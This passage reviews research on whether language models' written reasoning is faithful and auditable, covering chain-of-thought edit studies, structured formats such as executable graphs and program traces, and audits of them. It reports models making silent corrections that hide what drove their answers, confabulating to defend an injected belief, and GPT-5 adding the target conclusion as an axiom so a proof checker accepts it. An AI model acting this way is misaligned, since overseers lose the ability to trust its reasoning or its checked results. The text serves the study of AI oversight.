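All of these results come from models that had to answer immediately, with Qwen 3's reasoning mode switched off. Other studies from 2026 used reasoning models and edited their reasoning partway through. That reasoning was prose, which has no rule C, but the studies do show how a model responds to a false step when it can write about it.

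Reasoning models usually recover from edits to their chain of thought and still answer correctly. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took problems in mathematics, science and logic that nine open models could all solve. They cut each model's reasoning at a chosen point, inserted text such as a wrong step or an invented mathematical fact, and had the model continue eight times. In most settings, the models still solved nearly every problem in at least five of the eight runs. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst.

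In one run, von Recum and colleagues inserted a false rule about multiplying two-digit numbers by 9. The model then wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the conditions of the problem. The researchers count this as robustness, and most users would agree, but a test like F_Strong would score it as a failure to follow the edit. It should also satisfy an overseer, because the text shows that the model rejected the step.

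Expressions of doubt seem to help with these recoveries. Von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase the reasoning so far, which made it more assertive. The share of doubtful sentences afterwards fell from the usual 15% to about 8%, and final answers got worse more consistently than after any other edit. They didn't test structures, but a checklist of true and false entries has no place for a doubtful remark like "wait". This may be one reason why models that must answer directly from a corrupted checklist so often give the answer it implies.

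A model can reject a false step without knowing that someone tampered with its reasoning. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked four large open models, including Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, whether anyone had modified their reasoning. The models did no better than chance (50%) without a warning that this was possible, and generally only slightly better with one. They often failed to notice that the second half of their reasoning was missing. If a model ignores an edited structure, it is therefore more likely to have worked out the answer some other way than to have spotted the edit. Napa and colleagues could not test the leading closed models, which don't let outsiders write the beginning of their reasoning.

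### Open and silent corrections

If rejecting an edit can be reasonable, a good test should ask whether the model says so. Han, Lee and Do built one, and *RFEval* (2026) is the largest edit study of reasoning models among those discussed here, with 7,186 items in seven kinds of task and twelve open models. For each item, OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer. The researchers put this at the start of the model's thinking and let it continue. An output counts as faithful only if three conditions hold:

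```
faithful = the original output is consistent
           and the output after the edit is consistent
           and the edit changed the conclusion of the reasoning or the answer
```

An output is consistent if its reasoning, explanation and answer all support the same conclusion, or if the model names the flaw that made it change its conclusion. In the film example, the planted argument might be that Oskeling studied in Lisbon and so was born in Portugal. The output is consistent if the model writes "she only studied there" and answers Norway, but inconsistent if it continues as though it accepted the argument and then answers Norway. Han and colleagues call the inconsistent case a silent correction.

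They found that 49.7% of the outputs were unfaithful. Faithfulness ranged from 73.3% for Qwen3-32B to 26.1% for Magistral-Small, with gpt-oss-120b at 27.5%. Models were least faithful on code (24%) and mathematics (28%), where they have to abandon the planted error at some point to reach the right answer. They were most faithful on legal questions (70%), where more than one line of argument can be defended.

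The third condition has some of the same problem as F_Strong. If a model openly rejects the planted argument and returns to its original reasoning and answer, the output fails because nothing has changed. But this can't account for most of the failures. The most common cause was inconsistency after the edit, and a model that had named the flaw would have passed the consistency condition. The gpt-oss models and Magistral-Small tended to abandon the planted argument immediately, without saying what was wrong with it. The Qwen and DeepSeek-R1 models more often became inconsistent at the end, where the explanation or answer contradicted the reasoning above it.

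Training appears to matter more than size. Han and colleagues compared versions of the same model and found that adding reinforcement learning to supervised training lowered the faithful share from 60.1% to 46.3% for MiMo-7B and from 61.4% to 50.9% for Olmo-3-7B. They suggest that this happens because the rewards depend mainly on the format and the final answer. With such a reward, a model scores the same whether it makes a correction silently or openly.

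An edit can also influence a model too strongly. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), researchers injected a false belief about the user's request into a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The user had asked for a haiku, but the model wrote a sonnet. When asked whether that was really the request, it insisted that the user had asked for a haiku and then a sonnet. The model returned to the right output only after a correction that named the true request, and even then its reasoning treated the correction as a change of mind by the user.

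None of these scores measures faithfulness directly. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) points out that there is no gold standard to compare them with, because nobody has an independent record of how the model reasoned. F_OOD on true corrections would be the most useful score for an overseer who wants to correct a structure, since it gives the chance that the correction takes effect. Silent corrections matter more to an overseer who only reads the record, because each one leaves a written argument that does not lead to the model's answer.

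## What happens when the answer can be reached only through the structure?

A model can ignore an edited checklist or work around a false step because it still has access to the question and the source when it writes its answer. Developers can remove that access by giving a new model call the structure and little else, or by having a program compute the answer from the structure.

### Inferring from selected facts

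In *Selection-Inference*, Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2022) split each reasoning step between two calls to a language model. The selection call gets the question and all the available facts. It can't invent a fact, because the model only scores the existing ones and the software takes those with the highest probability. The inference call gets the selected facts but not the question, and writes one new fact that follows from them. The software adds this fact to the list and repeats the cycle a set number of times, and the last new fact is the answer.

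For *The Lantern Weir*, two cycles would be enough:

| Cycle | Selected facts | New fact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oskeling directed The Lantern Weir; Oskeling was born in Velsund | The director of The Lantern Weir was born in Velsund |
| 2 | The director of The Lantern Weir was born in Velsund; Velsund is in Norway | The director of The Lantern Weir was born in Norway |

The call that writes "Norway" is not given the question or any mention of Portugal. Because the town is invented, the call would have no other source for Norway if someone changed it to Iceland in the last selected fact. If the town were real, the model could still recall the country. Creswell and colleagues say that the model cannot bypass the selected facts, which is reasonable for their tests because many of the facts concern made-up people and animals.

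One test question was what colour Greg is. The system selected the facts that Brian is a lion and that Brian is white, and inferred that lions are white. It then selected the fact that Greg is a lion and answered "white". A reader can see that the system inferred the rule about lions from a single lion, and could replace the rule and rerun the later step.

On ten logic tasks, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 58.75% with this method and 41.32% with chain-of-thought, while a model 40 times larger scored 44.03% with chain-of-thought. These scores are now mainly of historical interest, but a later experiment in the same work is still useful to an auditor. When Creswell and colleagues trained separate copies of the model for selection and inference, the inference copy soon got more than 99% of single steps right. Selection was harder, especially at the start of a long proof, which requires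 planning ahead. The selection call also sees the question, so its choice of facts could be biased towards an answer the model is already inclined to give. Creswell and Shanahan's follow-up, *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (2022), again limits selection to statements from the context, which prevents invented facts but not a biased choice among real ones.

### Answering sub-questions separately

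*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) divided up the question instead of the facts. When asked whether The Shins formed before Paramore, the model first wrote two sub-questions, one about when each band formed. Two fresh calls, neither of which included the original question, answered 1996 for The Shins and 2004 for Paramore. A final call received the original question, the sub-questions and their answers, and chose "yes".

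They compared this method with ordinary chain-of-thought and with a version in which the model wrote the sub-questions and answers in a single output. They ran all three on 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four tests, using one model built on the same base as Claude 1.3.

| Measure | Chain-of-thought | Sub-questions, one output | Sub-questions, separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
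| Answers that changed after a mistake in the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

The middle column shows how much of the improvement comes from the format alone. Writing sub-questions made the model respond much more often to mistakes in its reasoning. But it hardly changed the result of the truncation test, and it made the model more likely to give in to a wrong suggestion from the user. Only the separate calls reduced the suggestion's influence, which never appeared in the written reasoning. Structure in a single output may therefore seem to improve faithfulness on one test and reduce it on another.

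The first of these results may also overstate the effect of the format. After inserting a mistake, the researchers had the model rewrite the rest of its reasoning. In prose, the model may notice and correct the mistake, and the test would then count the reasoning as ignored. A short list of dates leaves less room for such corrections.

Separate calls only partly prevent the model from answering directly. The final call still sees the question, so a model that already knows which band is older can ignore the dates. Separate calls also caused new failures, because the model sometimes wrote sub-questions that made no sense without the original question. More recent models are better at this. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) had Qwen2.5 72B break questions into steps and checked 120 of the resulting plans by hand. Most were usable, but weaker models were less reliable,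 and the main experiments used only plans that people had verified.

### Training a model to answer from its own notes

Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, removed the question from the final call altogether. The model reads the question and writes its reasoning in prose, then answers with only that reasoning in view. They trained it with this reward:

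```
R = ln p(correct answer | trained model's reasoning)
    − ln p'(correct answer | original model's reasoning)
```

Here p is the probability that the model in training assigns to the correct answer, and p' is the probability that an untrained copy assigns to it, given the copy's own reasoning. The reward is high when the reasoning from the model in training makes the correct answer much more likely than the copy's reasoning does.

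Hiding the question lowered Llama 3.1 8B's scores surprisingly little on most tests. The model scored 57.1% on GSM8K, against 63.3% for a similarly trained version that could still see the question. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge it scored slightly higher, 79.9% to 78.6%. The largest loss was on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, where it scored 55.5% against 68.7%. When Viteri and colleagues corrupted the reasoning, the probability of the correct answer fell further for the model that could not see the question, so it relied more on what it had written.

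The model could still defeat the purpose by working out the answer immediately and hiding it in the reasoning. Viteri and colleagues showed that Llama's reasoning also helped other models answer, even the much older GPT-2, so a private code is unlikely. But a sentence that states the answer would help other models just as well. Viteri and colleagues reply that the model can't solve a hard problem while reading it, so it has to work it out in the reasoning. That reply gets weaker as models learn to solve harder problems without writing anything.

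### A graph that a program can run

A program can't recall the answer or read the question, so it blocks the direct route more completely. In 2023, Lyu and colleagues reported the best few-shot results on 7 of 10 datasets with a system that turns a question into code, runs it, and takes a vote over several attempts. They saw this as evidence that faithfulness and accuracy go together, though some of the gain may just come from programs being better at arithmetic. But a survey, *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), lists several later studies in which translating a problem and calling a symbolic tool also beat direct prompting on multi-step logic.

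In Structural Chain-of-Thought, Senatorov and colleagues train a model to write a computation graph. Each node is either a number from the problem or an operation on earlier nodes. One of their examples concerns Natalia, who sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. How many did she sell altogether? In a simplified notation, a graph for this problem is:

```
april = 48                      number
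two   = 2                       number
may   = divide(april, two)      48 / 2  = 24
total = add(april, may)         48 + 24 = 72

links:  april → may,  two → may,  april → total,  may → total
```

A program works through the nodes in order and returns the value of the last one, 72. If an overseer changes the 2 to a 4, the program recalculates May as 12 and the total as 60 without calling the model again.

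In the first of two training stages, the model imitates reference graphs, which GPT-4o wrote for the arithmetic problems. Senatorov and colleagues kept only graphs that produced the right answer and ended in an operation. If a graph didn't have to end in an operation, it could contain the answer, such as 72, as a number and not use its other nodes.

In the second stage, the model writes 16 graphs for each problem, and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. For arithmetic, the score adds up three rewards:

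| What the reward checks | Points |
|---|---|
| Format | +2 if valid, −2 if not |
| Result of running the graph | +3 if correct, +1 if within 10%, +0.5 if within 20%, −0.5 if further off, down to −2 if there is no valid graph |
| Node values shared with the reference graph | +1 for each, or a penalty for an empty or invalid graph |

If the reference is the graph above, a perfect copy earns 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 points. A model that misread "half as many" as "twice as many" would get 96 for May and 144 in total. It would still earn 2 points for the format and 2 for the numbers 48 and 2, but lose half a point for the result, for a total of 3.5. On proof tasks, the rewards instead depend on how closely the cited sentences and the links match those of a reference proof.

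The third reward is meant to discourage shortcuts that reach the right answer by the wrong steps. In a test with Qwen 3 4B on one dataset, it made no visible difference to accuracy, which was 43.88% with the reward and 44.00% without it.

### Results on five benchmarks

Senatorov and colleagues trained four small models with 2 to 4 billion parameters: Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B, Falcon 3 3B and Qwen 3 4B. GSM8k+ contains school word problems with altered arithmetic, iGSM contains computer-generated word problems, and MATH contains competition problems. The score for Entailment (from EntailmentBank) and ProofWriter is the share of proofs that fully match a reference. The table gives averages over the four models.

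| Benchmark | Free reasoning, imitation | Free reasoning, rewards | Graph, imitation | Graph, imitation then rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k+ | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| iGSM | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| MATH | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Entailment | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| ProofWriter | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

Graphs with reward training came first on every benchmark except MATH, but some of the leads overstate the benefit of graphs. On the two proof tasks, the free-reasoning models earned rewards only for the answer and the format, so they had little reason to reproduce a reference proof. On iGSM, the lead over imitated free reasoning comes almost entirely from Gemma, which scored 0.57 with graphs and 0.21 without. The lead for each of the other three models was one to three percentage points.

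The loss on MATH is much larger than any of these gains. Free reasoning scored 0.61 and graphs scored 0.19, lower than the 0.26 scored by models trained to write only the answer. Senatorov and colleagues partly blame memorised solutions, which free reasoning can reproduce and a graph can't. They tested for memorisation by checking whether other MATH problems made a problem's text less predictable to the model, which suggests the model had seen the text before. This happened for 45.9% of MATH problems with Qwen 3 4B, against 14.9% for a model whose training data predates MATH.

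Memorisation is unlikely to explain all of it. The graphs allow only six operations (add, subtract, multiply, divide, power and remainder), but competition problems often need a proof by cases, a diagram or an unknown to solve for. The format has no place for that work, so a model has to do it before writing the first node. Bare equations failed on GSM8K in 2022 for much the same reason. For three of the four models, over 70% of failures on MATH were wrong operations or formulas in otherwise well-formed graphs.

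The graphs are often much shorter than free reasoning, which leaves less to read for someone checking the output by hand. On iGSM, Qwen 3 4B wrote an average of 233 tokens with graphs and 1,423 after reward training on free reasoning, about six times as many. But the same model wrote only 112 tokens when it imitated short worked solutions in prose, with almost the same accuracy (0.65 against 0.66). Much of the saving therefore comes from avoiding the long outputs that ordinary reward training encourages.

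### Letting the model write the answer as well

In those experiments, only the program gave an answer. For their tests of faithfulness, Senatorov and colleagues had the model write its own answer after the graph, which again lets it answer without relying on the graph. They added two rewards, one for a correct written answer and one for a written answer that matches the graph's result. Each adds 3 points if the answer passes and subtracts half a point if it fails.

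When the graph is wrong, these two rewards don't favour using it over bypassing it. Suppose Natalia's graph gives 144, but the correct answer is 72. A model that answers 144 gains 3 points for matching the graph and loses half a point for being wrong, while one that answers 72 gains 3 points for being right and loses half a point for the mismatch, so both score 2.5.

The researchers then edited the graphs by replacing a node or an operation. They report that after reward training, the answer fit both the original and the edited structure in a larger share of cases (F_Strong) on MATH, iGSM and ProofWriter. The table shows the reason for this rise in two of the models. Each cell gives the figure after imitation alone, then after reward training.

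| Model and benchmark | Answer fits own graph | Answer fits edited graph | Fits both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, MATH | 35% → 88% | 45% → 47% | 18% → 42% |
| Qwen 3 4B, MATH | 54% → 69% | 52% → 54% | 30% → 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, iGSM | 77% → 98% | 67% → 66% | 43% → 50% |
| Qwen 3 4B, iGSM | 87% → 90% | 60% → 65% | 48% → 48% |

With reward training, the models learned to agree with their own graphs, but they followed edited graphs about as often as before. The middle column therefore gives little support to Senatorov and colleagues' conclusion that an edit changes the answer more reliably after this training. An overseer who wants edits to take effect would do better to run the edited graph and ignore the written answer.

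### When plus no longer means plus

GSM8k+ shows how much a written answer can differ from the graph beside it. Senatorov and colleagues took ordinary school problems and redefined the four arithmetic signs in the prompt. In one problem, a + b might mean a + b − 2. If only the plus sign changed this way in the clips problem, the graph would look the same, but running it would give 70.

After reward training, running Qwen 3 4B's graphs gave the correct new answer in 44.29% of cases. The answer the model wrote was correct in only 0.20% of cases and matched the answer to the original, unaltered problem in 42.0%. In the clips example, the graph would give 70 and the model would then write 72. F_Strong was zero for all four models.

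Senatorov and colleagues think that the model recalls the original answers from its training data. That may be right, but another explanation fits the figures at least as well. The model may read its own graph and do the arithmetic in the usual way, ignoring the new definitions. It would then get the original answer in roughly the cases where its graph is right, and 42.0% is close to 44.29%. Problems with new numbers as well as new signs would distinguish the two explanations, because the model couldn't have memorised their answers.

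Before any training, with only two examples in the prompt, Qwen 3 4B wrote the correct new answer 21.22% of the time. Training it to imitate graphs cut this to 0.51%. The trained model has to answer straight after the graph, which probably leaves it no room to work through unfamiliar arithmetic.

The score of 44.29% also calls for some caution. The program applies the new definitions, which don't change the graph, so the model can write the graph for the original problem, even from a memorised solution. The result is good evidence that running a graph keeps the model's habits from affecting the answer, but it doesn't show that the model understood the new definitions.

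### What running the structure leaves open

Running a graph guarantees only that the answer follows from the graph. The graph may still not be a fair reading of the question, as the total of 144 clips illustrates, and there isn't always one correct reading to compare it with. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026), which translates descriptions of software into formal conditions, aims only for *a* faithful translation because ordinary language is ambiguous. The guarantee also doesn't cover the last step in *Logic-LM*, where a language model may put the solver's result back into words.

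Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, tested whether models exploit this freedom. The study gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 303 logic problems in English. The models had to translate each problem into Lean, a formal language with a program that checks proofs, and then prove the conclusion true or false. Lean rejects invalid proofs, but it accepts whatever axioms the model supplies. If a model added "Oskeling was born in Portugal" as an axiom, Lean would accept a proof that the director was born in Portugal.

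The models seldom did anything like this when they translated and proved in one pass. When they could choose the verdict, 94% to 98% of their "true" and "false" verdicts were right, and they usually reported "uncertain" or failure if they couldn't find a proof. This held even when the prompt told them which verdict to prove and hinted that a literal translation might not be enough.

Splitting the job into two calls made things worse. The first call wrote the translation, and the second was supposed to prove the conclusion from it without changing it, but GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases that Kim and colleagues classified, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. Separate calls help only if the later one can't bypass the structure, and here it could still see the original problem and write new axioms. A program can at least catch these additions by comparing the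 two versions of the translation.

DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the locked translation. Its mistakes were in the translation itself, which made them harder to find. In one single-pass run, a problem mentioned a design by Max, and the model translated this as a design that Max adores. Its reasoning stated this interpretation. The proof was valid but the verdict was wrong, and the model that Kim and colleagues used as a judge missed the error. In this case, an overseer would have learned more from the model's written reasoning than from the checked proof.

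### Rewarding steps that the evidence supports

Training might make a structure true to its source, even if execution can't. *FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewards models for reasoning steps that rest on the evidence a question needs. Its steps are in prose, but the same check could apply to triples. The check requires a dataset that marks which documents each question needs. For the film question, a step about Oskeling's birthplace would pass, but a true step about filming in Portugal would fail because the answer doesn't depend on it.

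The model writes several outputs for each question, and training compares their scores. A second program, the verifier, then decides which steps receive the credit or the blame. In the setting that worked best, the rule was:

| Output's score | Step rests on the needed evidence | Step does not |
|---|---|---|
| Above the group's average | Full credit | No credit |
| At or below the average | No blame | Full blame |

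A lucky guess therefore earns nothing for its unsupported steps, and a sound step isn't punished because the model went wrong later.

The score depends on how good the model was before training. Let x be the share of questions it answered correctly and y the share it answered wrongly. A correct answer earns y points, a wrong one loses x, and "I don't know" earns nothing if the question has an answer. On the training data, Qwen2.5 7B began with x at about 0.59 and y at about 0.16, so guessing scores better on average than "I don't know" only if the model's chance of being right is above 0.59 / (0.59 + 0.16), or roughly 79%. Some questions lack a document they need, as if someone had deleted the sentence that places Velsund in Norway, and for those "I don't know" counts as correct.

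During training, the share of Qwen's steps that the evidence supported rose from 51.4% to 82.5%. It did not rise meaningfully under ordinary reward training. Averaged over three question sets, 7.3% of answers were wrong, compared with 14.4% under ordinary reward training, while about 82% were correct with either method. Most of the reduction came from how answers were scored, which alone lowered wrong answers to 8.8%. Checking the steps as well lowered them to 7.3% and recovered some correct answers that the scoring alone had lost.

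Gui and colleagues call this reasoning faithful, meaning that its steps rest on the right evidence. The model can still bypass those steps, because it can see the documents when it writes its answer. A developer could address both problems by using their method to reward triples that the evidence supports, then having a program derive the answer from those triples. The reward would still depend on evidence labels, which most real questions don't have.

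## What errors can an auditor find in a structure that are hard to find in prose?

Many tasks can't be turned into a graph that a program runs, because some steps require reading and judgment. An auditor can still check a structured record of such a task for gaps, which are hard to see in prose. A paragraph that skips a rule may contain only true sentences, so a reader notices the gap only by knowing what should be there. If the model names each step, a program can count the steps.

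### A trace with a missing step

In *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to write its reasoning like the log of a running program. Each step has a name from a short list made for the task, followed by its inputs and its output. The model writes every output itself instead of running a program, so a step can do things that ordinary code can't, such as finding a patient's temperature in a doctor's notes.

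Their main tests were medical calculations. The simplified trace below is for an invented score that gives one point for each of three signs of illness. The patient has a temperature of 38.6 °C, a heart rate of 82 and a breathing rate of 24.

```
analyze_input(note, question)                  → rules: [temperature above 38,

heart rate above 90,

breathing rate above 20]
get_data(note, "temperature")                  → 38.6
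evaluate_rule("temperature above 38", 38.6)    → 1
get_data(note, "breathing rate")               → 24
evaluate_rule("breathing rate above 20", 24)   → 1
sum_rules(1, 1)                                → 2
```

The model never checked the heart rate, but the total is still right because a heart rate of 82 earns no point. Leng and colleagues give a similar example and point out that training which rewards only correct answers would reinforce the omission. In prose, the same reasoning might read "The patient has a fever and is breathing fast, so the score is 2", and few readers would notice that the heart rate is missing.

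A structured audit is a test that a program runs on the trace. Leng and colleagues wrote theirs as short queries on a table with one row per step. In simplified form, one of them is:

```
rules     = the list that analyze_input returned     (here 3 rules)
evaluated = all steps named evaluate_rule            (here 2 steps)
pass if the number of steps in "evaluated" equals the number of rules
```

This trace fails because 2 does not equal 3. The program can run the same audit on thousands of traces without medical knowledge or the correct answer.

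### What a failed audit predicts

Leng and colleagues divided the calculations into two tasks. In one, the model applies a list of rules like those above, and in the other, it puts the patient's values into a formula. The prompt supplies the rules or the formula. The table shows some of the audits for the model they trained.

| Task | Audit | Traces that failed | Accuracy when failed | Accuracy when passed |
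|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | One evaluation step per rule | 14.0% | 21% | 47% |
| Rules | Patient data looked up for every rule | 13.4% | 22% | 47% |
| Rules | Points added up correctly | 20.3% | 26% | 48% |
| Formulas | Result in the right format | 22.0% | 77% | 86% |
| Formulas | Arithmetic exactly right | 49.0% | 84% | 83% |

On the rule-based task, a failed audit is a good reason to distrust the answer, but over half of the traces that passed the first audit still led to a wrong answer. By these figures, that audit flags only about a fifth of all the wrong answers. It also can't show that the skipped rule caused the error, because a score with many rules gives the model more chances both to skip a rule and to misread the notes.

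The formula audits predicted little about accuracy, and neither of the differences shown is statistically significant. Nearly half of the traces failed the arithmetic audit, but their answers were no less accurate. Rounding probably explains some of this, since the audit requires exact equality while the benchmark accepts answers within a tolerance.

Leng and colleagues acknowledge that their audits usually miss a step that is present but wrong. If the model had read the breathing rate as 14, the trace would have had the same layout and a wrong total. On the rule-based task, for instance, each reported audit failed fewer than 5% of the traces from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an untrained comparison model given two worked examples in its prompt, yet only 31% of its answers were right. Claude Sonnet 3.5, prompted the same way, behaved more like the trained model. The audit for one evaluation step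 per rule failed 15.8% of its traces, and its accuracy was 18% on the traces that failed and 43% on those that passed.

A person also has to write each audit. Leng and colleagues compare this to software testing, where a program can pass every test and still contain a bug that nobody thought to test for.

### Flagging unusual sequences

Their second method, the typicality audit, reduces each trace to its step names, so the example becomes *analyze_input, get_data, evaluate_rule, get_data, evaluate_rule, sum_rules*. A statistical model then learns from many such sequences which patterns are common and assigns each sequence a probability. The simplest version uses only how often each step name occurs, while others use runs of two or three steps. No one has to specify what a good trace contains, and no version uses the correct answers. The audit passes the most probable third of the traces,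 fails the least probable third, and gives no verdict on the rest.

On the formula task, the trained model was right in 72% of the least typical traces and 97% of the most typical, according to the version of the typicality measure with the clearest result. On the rule-based task, the simplest version separated traces that were right 32% of the time from traces that were right 57% of the time. Typicality therefore predicted errors on the formula task, where the handwritten audits mostly didn't.

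The reason may just be that unusual sequences come from unusual or longer calculations, which could be harder. A low probability would still help an auditor decide which traces to read first, but it doesn't show which step is wrong, or whether any step is.

The pattern reversed for Claude Sonnet 3.5 on the rule-based task. Its least typical traces were right 46% of the time and its most typical traces 32%, although this difference could be chance. Leng and colleagues note that when a model is usually wrong, its typical traces may be wrong too. The same would apply to misconduct, since a model that took the same improper shortcut every time would produce typical traces.

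### Steps that use more than their stated inputs

The trace format comes from *Watch Your Steps* (Cohen and Cohen, 2024). Its method, Program Trace Prompting, gets a model to write such traces by putting a few examples in the prompt, without any training. Cohen and Cohen used it to test whether each output comes from the inputs listed next to it, which a reader would normally assume.

Cohen and Cohen call a step modular if its output depends only on the kind of step and its stated inputs. For step i, with name f, inputs x and output y, this means:

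```
P( y_i | f_i, x_i )  =  P( y_i | all names and inputs up to step i, all earlier outputs )
```

A step that isn't modular bypasses its own inputs, much as a model can bypass a whole structure.

Cohen and Cohen demonstrated the problem on a task about whether a sentence such as "Santi Cazorla scored a touchdown" is plausible. One step finds the player's sport, another finds the sport the action belongs to, and a third compares the two. They removed the player's sport from the third step's inputs, which should have made the comparison impossible. Accuracy was 98.4%, compared with 97.4% for the normal version. The model was evidently taking the missing sport from earlier in the trace.

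To detect this, Cohen and Cohen run one step on its own with only its stated inputs, put the new output into the trace, and have the model continue from there. In the sports task, the isolated step agreed with the original only 56.8% of the time, but final accuracy was still 97.4% because the model often added a second comparison and got that one right with the earlier text in view. Tests that edit the trace but look only at final answers could miss this kind of repair, so they also check whether the number and order of the steps change.

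Most steps did well on this test. Researchers used Anthropic's Sonnet 3 to examine steps from 12 language tasks and found a clear change in only three steps. One may have come from restarting the model partway through the trace, and the other two were in a task about translation errors. The researchers also found a clear case in evaluating true-or-false expressions. The test can reveal that a step uses hidden information, but it can't prove that a step uses none.

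Cohen and Cohen also labelled the wrong answers by hand. In 78% of them, at least one step had a wrong output. In the other 22%, every output looked right for its inputs, but the model had run the wrong steps or passed along the wrong values. In one trace, the model found that Cazorla plays soccer but then entered "rugby" in the comparison. Cohen and Cohen say that even careful annotators find such errors hard to spot. A program could catch many of the copying mistakes by checking whether each input matches an earlier output, a check it couldn't easily run on prose.

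### Building the structure afterwards

An auditor can also let the model reason in prose and convert the text into a structure later. *Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs* converts it into graph paths. AprèsCoT, the system in *A Framework for Explaining LLM Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs*, retrieves the part of a knowledge graph relevant to the question, turns the model's output into triples and looks for matches. If a triple has no match, the model may have invented it or the graph may be incomplete, and a person still has to decide which.

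Looking up facts doesn't test whether one step follows from another. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, built a system for this that processes each step of the chain of thought as follows:

1. A language model translates the step into a logical formula.
2. A logic solver checks the new formula against those it has already accepted.
3. If the formula neither follows from them nor contradicts them, the language model proposes a supporting premise from the source or from common sense, and the solver tries again.
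4. The system accepts the step or labels it as contradictory, unsupported or untranslatable.

In one example, Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with a parent, and a document says that children under 21 who live with a parent qualify for a benefit. The model reasons that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. Nothing accepted so far connects birth years with ages, so the system adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year, and the step then follows. The prose never stated this premise, but an auditor can now see it and dispute it.

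If the model had written "at most 15", the step would fail even though Charlie would still qualify. Feng and colleagues say the solver would find a contradiction, but by their definitions the step would only be unsupported, since someone who is at most 18 could also be at most 15.

The next table gives their results with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The last column follows from the others.

| Questions | Chains that passed | Correct answers, all chains | Correct answers when passed | Correct answers when failed |
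|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (ProofWriter) | 45.2% | 75.8% | 94.1% | 61% |
| Tax law (SARA) | 15.2% | 80.0% | 87.0% | 79% |
| Biomedicine (BioASQ) | 25.3% | 81.4% | 84.3% | 80% |

Feng and colleagues call a pass a strong predictor of a correct answer. This holds for the logic puzzles, but in biomedicine the answer was almost as likely to be right when the chain failed. A failed chain that reaches the right answer may still have a real gap in its argument, which the system is meant to find. But an auditor who investigated every failure would have to read three quarters of the biomedical chains and 85% of the tax law chains.

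Feng and colleagues also had the model revise its reasoning using the error reports. On the logic puzzles, this made the reasoning easier to verify but did not improve accuracy. The share that passed verification rose from 45.2% to 60.1%, while accuracy fell from 75.8% to 74.1%.

As with Canoğlu and Qara's proof trees, the translation into logic may be wrong. Here a language model also supplies the missing premises, so a false premise could make a bad step look valid. Another model screens these premises, and it rated 84% to 93% of the common-sense ones acceptable.

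### Checking one piece at a time

The auditor is often a language model itself, and it may do better on small pieces than on a long argument. In *Graph of Verification*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues had the same models check reasoning piece by piece and as a whole. Their score combines the share of sound solutions that the model approves with the share of flawed ones in which it finds the first error.

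In their first test, each solution starts with a row of numbers and adds each neighbouring pair to make the next row, until one number is left. Eight starting numbers require 28 additions, and about half of the solutions had one wrong digit. Qwen2.5 72B scored 49.5 when it checked the whole solution at once and 98.1 when it checked each addition separately, seeing only the numbers involved. With two starting numbers, which require only one addition, it scored about 99 either way. A calculator would check these sums better, but the test shows how badly a model can do at finding a simple error in a long text.

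The second test used mathematical solutions written in prose. Fang and colleagues thought splitting these into single steps was too unreliable, so the model checked one paragraph at a time with the earlier paragraphs in view. On Olympiad-level problems, Qwen2.5 32B's score rose from 35.9 to 65.2. Llama 3.3 70B's score rose from 46.0 to 60.5, but it also raised more false alarms, approving 64.6% of the sound solutions, down from 90.0%.

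An overseer can therefore get much of this benefit without asking the model for a structure, since ordinary paragraph breaks were enough. But paragraphs don't show which earlier statements each step needs. In the addition test, a list of those statements let the auditor ignore everything else.

### A jury that had the reference answer

Dividing up an argument doesn't help if the auditor can't judge the pieces. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, using free-form reasoning about security flaws in code. A jury of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-4.1 saw the code, the reference answer, and another model's reasoning and answer. It had to label the analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect.

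On 59 analyses by DeepSeek-14B, the jury's labels matched the human labels 42% of the time. Labelling every analysis "correct" would have matched 53%. Across three models, the jury labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. It did somewhat better when it only had to separate correct analyses from all others, but the improvement over guessing the more common label was not statistically significant.

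In one case, a model claimed that hidden null characters, which mark the end of a string in C, would make a program reserve too little memory. The program measured a string's length and reserved enough space for two copies. The claim was false because the measuring function and the copying functions all stop at the same null character. The jury accepted the analysis unanimously, but two human reviewers rejected it.

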